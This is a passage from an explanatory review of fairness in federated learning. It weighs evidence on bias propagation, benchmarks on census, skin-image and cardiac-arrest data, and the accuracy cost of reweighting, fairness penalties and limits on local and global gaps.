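Joint training raised accuracy on every task, but its effect on fairness depended on the task. For employment and insurance, the gaps between sexes and between races narrowed, and federated training did at least as well as pooled training. For income, the gap between the sexes widened under both pooled and federated training. The paper's abstract says that federated training produces more bias than pooled training, but this holds in only three of the seven rows.

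Even for income and sex, the difference between the joint regimes is uncertain. The pooled model's equalised-odds gap had a standard deviation of 0.030 across the five runs, so its 0.021 advantage over the federated model could be chance. The demographic-parity gap, which is less noisy, was 0.167 with standalone training, 0.203 with pooling and 0.217 with federated training. About 70% of the increase from standalone to federated training also occurred with pooling.

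The racial gaps are probably overestimated under every regime, because each one compares the two groups that are furthest apart out of nine, and some groups have very few members in many states. With nine groups of ten people and a true approval rate of 50% in every group, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.47.

When predicting income, FedProx and three other federated algorithms had gaps between the sexes of 0.199 to 0.203, nearly the same as FedAvg. SCAFFOLD's gap was 0.099, but its accuracy of 0.695 was below that of standalone training. A small gap is not an achievement in an inaccurate model, because a model that makes the same prediction for everyone has no gap.

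### Does bias spread between participants?

Chang and Shokri attribute the larger gaps to what they call bias propagation. They count a participant as biased if its standalone model has a large gap. In their account, such a participant's local training makes the shared model depend more on a person's sex, and the server then averages this change into the model that everybody receives. Biased participants get a fairer model than their standalone one, while the least biased get a less fair one.

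On income and sex, most participants had a larger gap under federated training than alone, and those with the largest standalone gaps gained the most fairness. This correlation between standalone gap and gain has the same flaw as the one in the blood-count study, because the gain is the standalone gap minus the federated gap. The appendix gives standard deviations of 0.071 and 0.050 for the two gaps, apparently between participants, and with those values the correlation would be about 0.82 even if the gaps were unrelated. Any single model for 51 populations, including a pooled one, would also tend to help the participants with the largest gaps and harm those with the smallest.

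Other evidence avoids this flaw. In each round, Chang and Shokri removed one participant's update from the average and measured how the other participants' gaps changed. Updates from more biased participants tended to widen the others' gaps, and the total effect of the five most biased grew throughout training. The records of biased participants would presumably affect a pooled model too, but the researchers didn't test this by leaving those records out of the pooled data.

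They also looked for the parameters responsible. Sex was one of the network's inputs, and 104 of the 1,792 parameters, or about 6%, were attached to it. Local training by the most biased participant enlarged these parameters relative to the rest of the first layer, while training by the least biased shrank them. The researchers then rescaled them in the finished federated model:

| Parameters attached to sex | Accuracy | Equalised-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap |
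|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 0.779 | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| Unchanged | 0.785 | 0.198 | 0.217 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Rescaling other parameters in the same layer hardly changed the gap. This shows that the model's use of sex causes most of the gap, but not where that use came from. Shrinking the same parameters would probably reduce the gap in a pooled model too. A network that didn't receive sex as an input could still infer it from related inputs, and the bias might then be spread over many more parameters.

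The best evidence that federated training itself affects fairness is how the dependence of predictions on sex changed during training. It fell steadily in the pooled model, but in the federated model it levelled off after about 100 rounds at a clearly higher value. The models also received different amounts of training, as one pass through the data gave the pooled network about 1,600 consecutive steps and the federated one about 32. The levelling-off makes it less likely that more rounds would have closed the gap, but a pooled run with equally few steps would have been a useful check.

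The face experiment is harder to explain by bias propagation because its participants had random shares of the same photographs, so none had systematically more biased data than the others. Federated training still gave a larger gap than pooling, 0.264 against 0.222. Something about the algorithm or its settings must have widened the gap, and the same could have happened in the income experiment. The study supports the claims that participants' updates carry their biases into the shared model and that FedAvg sometimes gives a larger gap than pooling, but it doesn't establish that the first causes the second.

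### Tests on other data

Chang and Shokri also used skin images from four clinics, with 1,500 training images per clinic. The gap in accuracy between the sexes averaged 0.029 with standalone training, 0.040 with pooling and 0.075 with FedAvg. FedAvg's larger gap reflects a federated model that trained badly: it was less accurate than standalone training at all four clinics, by 6 to 18 points, and varied greatly between runs. Each clinic had only 400 held-out images, so at 75% accuracy an average gap of about 0.035 would arise by chance.

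Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2025), in *FeDa4Fair*, again used census income data from the same 51 regions. They removed records until every region's local model had a demographic-parity gap above 0.09. The gap was larger for sex in 22 regions and larger in the other 29 for race, which they reduced to white and other. FedAvg gave most participants a larger gap than their local model did for both attributes. This agrees with the earlier finding, but the data come from the same source. The local models in this comparison were boosted decision trees (XGBoost), so some of the difference may come from the type of model.

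The researchers built the benchmark to include participants with conflicting aims. In *Benefits of the Federation?*, Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) had examined when individual participants benefit from fair federated training. They concluded that the federation's objective has to match its participants' different needs. For example, a hospital whose model is unfair by race gains little from a federation that corrects only for sex.

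### Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest

The regimes can also produce almost the same gap between groups. *FairFML* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used 7,425 North American cases in which a patient's heart had stopped outside hospital and restarted before arrival. A logistic regression predicted which patients would leave hospital with good brain function, which 10.7% of them did. Its seven variables included age, heart rhythm and whether a bystander had attempted resuscitation, but not sex.

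The researchers divided the patients into four or six artificial sites with different mixes of race or age. They trained models under the three ordinary regimes, and also trained federated models with a fairness penalty that compares the average scores of men and women who had the same outcome. The printed formula for the penalty lacks a square or an absolute value, so it would reward reversing the gap. Each table cell gives the AUC and then the equalised-odds gap between the sexes, averaged over the sites.

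| Division | Standalone | Pooled | FedAvg | FedAvg with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four sites | 0.874 / 0.135 | 0.875 / 0.123 | 0.876 / 0.119 | 0.867 / 0.066 |
| Age, four sites | 0.863 / 0.118 | 0.868 / 0.126 | 0.869 / 0.123 | 0.862 / 0.061 |
| Race, six sites | 0.896 / 0.121 | 0.896 / 0.124 | 0.892 / 0.116 | 0.881 / 0.069 |
| Age, six sites | 0.885 / 0.142 | 0.890 / 0.155 | 0.887 / 0.146 | 0.876 / 0.062 |

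Without the penalty, no regime was clearly fairer, although FedAvg had a slightly smaller gap than pooling in all four divisions. All regimes probably learned similar models, because a logistic regression with seven inputs needs few records and every site had over a thousand. The penalty roughly halved the gap and lowered the AUC by 0.006 to 0.015 compared with pooling.

Li and colleagues report that their method improves fairness by up to 65% over the pooled model. That figure is for a version with personalised models, and it compares a federated model that has the penalty with a pooled model that lacks it. A hospital could add the same penalty to a pooled or standalone model. The results for single sites are also very noisy. The smallest site had 85 patients with good outcomes, of whom about 26 were in the test data. If about ten of these were women, one patient would change the rate for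 women by about ten percentage points.

### What it costs to narrow the gap

Reweighting is the simplest remedy. Before training, each participant weights its records so that outcome and group are unrelated. In the bank example, the 20 high-earning women would each count 1.5 times and the 40 high-earning men 0.75 times, so that both groups contribute 30 high earners. The weights for the other applicants keep each group's total at 100.

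Chang and Shokri tested reweighting on the income task. Reweighting by sex cut the equalised-odds gap between the sexes from 0.198 to 0.045, well below the standalone gap of 0.146, and accuracy fell only from 0.785 to 0.781. Reweighting by race was less effective, cutting the racial gap from 0.514 to 0.367. Correcting for one attribute didn't help with the other. After reweighting by sex, the racial gap was practically unchanged at 0.521. In tests by Heilmann and colleagues, penalising the gap between the sexes reduced it for every participant, but the racial gap was larger than in the local models.

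Reweighting and penalties within each participant's data target local gaps, which, as the college example shows, may leave a global one. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise the global gap directly. Let $a_k$ be the share of participant $k$'s records that belong to women with a favourable prediction, $c_k$ the same share for men, and $b$ and $d$ the overall shares of women and men. The global difference in favourable rates is then

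$$\sum_k w_k\Big(\frac{a_k}{b}-\frac{c_k}{d}\Big)$$

where $w_k$ is the participant's share of all records. For the college, the terms in brackets are 0.32 and −1.28, and their average is −0.48, as it should be. Participants only need to send these summary figures for the server to tell them in which direction to correct. The method even works if one participant has only women and another only men, where no local gap exists.

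Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, calculated how much accuracy is lost by limiting both gaps. They first trained an ordinary model with FedAvg. Each participant then reported how often the model was right for each group and outcome, and the server found the correct-prediction rates that gave the highest accuracy within the limits. To reach those rates, participants sometimes replaced the model's prediction with a fixed answer chosen at random.

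The table gives the local and global fairness gaps and the accuracy. The fairness measure is demographic parity for income, equalised odds for skin images and equal opportunity for insurance. Equal opportunity compares only people who truly have the favourable outcome.

| Task and groups | FedAvg | Both gaps limited | Only the global gap limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.287, 0.226, 84.5% | 0.039, 0.003, 81.0% | 0.155, 0.003, 81.0% |
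| Insurance, race | 0.103, 0.062, 77.8% | 0.041, 0.001, 76.4% | 0.163, 0.001, 76.6% |
| Skin images, sex | 0.421, 0.198, 75.4% | 0.113, 0.056, 69.4% | 0.241, 0.048, 74.9% |

Limiting both the global and local fairness gaps reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 6.0 points. On the skin images, the local limit caused nearly all of that loss. On the insurance data, limiting only the global gap raised the average local gap from 0.103 to 0.163, so a federation that reports only a global figure could hide growing unfairness at its members.

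The accuracy lost by narrowing the gaps also depends on how much participants differ. Duan and colleagues divided the skin images among five participants and varied the proportion of women. Reducing both gaps from 0.3 to 0.05 lowered accuracy by 5.5% of its initial value when women made up 40% of every participant's data, and by 8.1% when the proportions ranged from 10% to 90%.

These accuracy losses are not the smallest possible, because the calculation considers only a simplified set of predictors. The accuracy figures also don't show that the random replacement could give two patients with identical images different diagnoses, or that it can equalise the groups partly by making predictions worse for the group that the original model served better.

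Some remedies seem to improve fairness without reducing overall performance. *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, a study of models that outline structures in X-rays, changed the loss and the order of the training examples. Differences between demographic groups shrank and overall performance improved under both pooled and federated training. Versions with added privacy protection did worse. Personalisation may also help, even when it isn't aimed at fairness. *Friends in Unexpected Places* (2024) found that models personalised for accuracy can have smaller local gaps between groups than FedAvg's shared model.

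A proper comparison of the regimes would apply the same fairness remedy to each. *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (2021) does this in theory and finds that fair federated training can achieve a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than fair local training, but that methods built on plain FedAvg do worse than fair training on pooled data. Few experiments test such rankings with real participants. According to Taik and colleagues, most group-fairness studies divide standard datasets artificially, and only one study they reviewed both addressed a real federated application and tested its method on data from that application.

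A federation also has to measure the gap between groups. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) warns that combining participants with conflicting biases can produce a model more biased than any participant's own, and that privacy rules can make this hard to detect. Small samples make it harder. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of the men who will need a ventilator but only 70% of the women. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the hospitals would need about 290 ventilated patients of each sex in their test data. If a fifth of patients need a ventilator, the five hospitals' 2,000 records contain only about 400 such patients, and some of those are needed for training.
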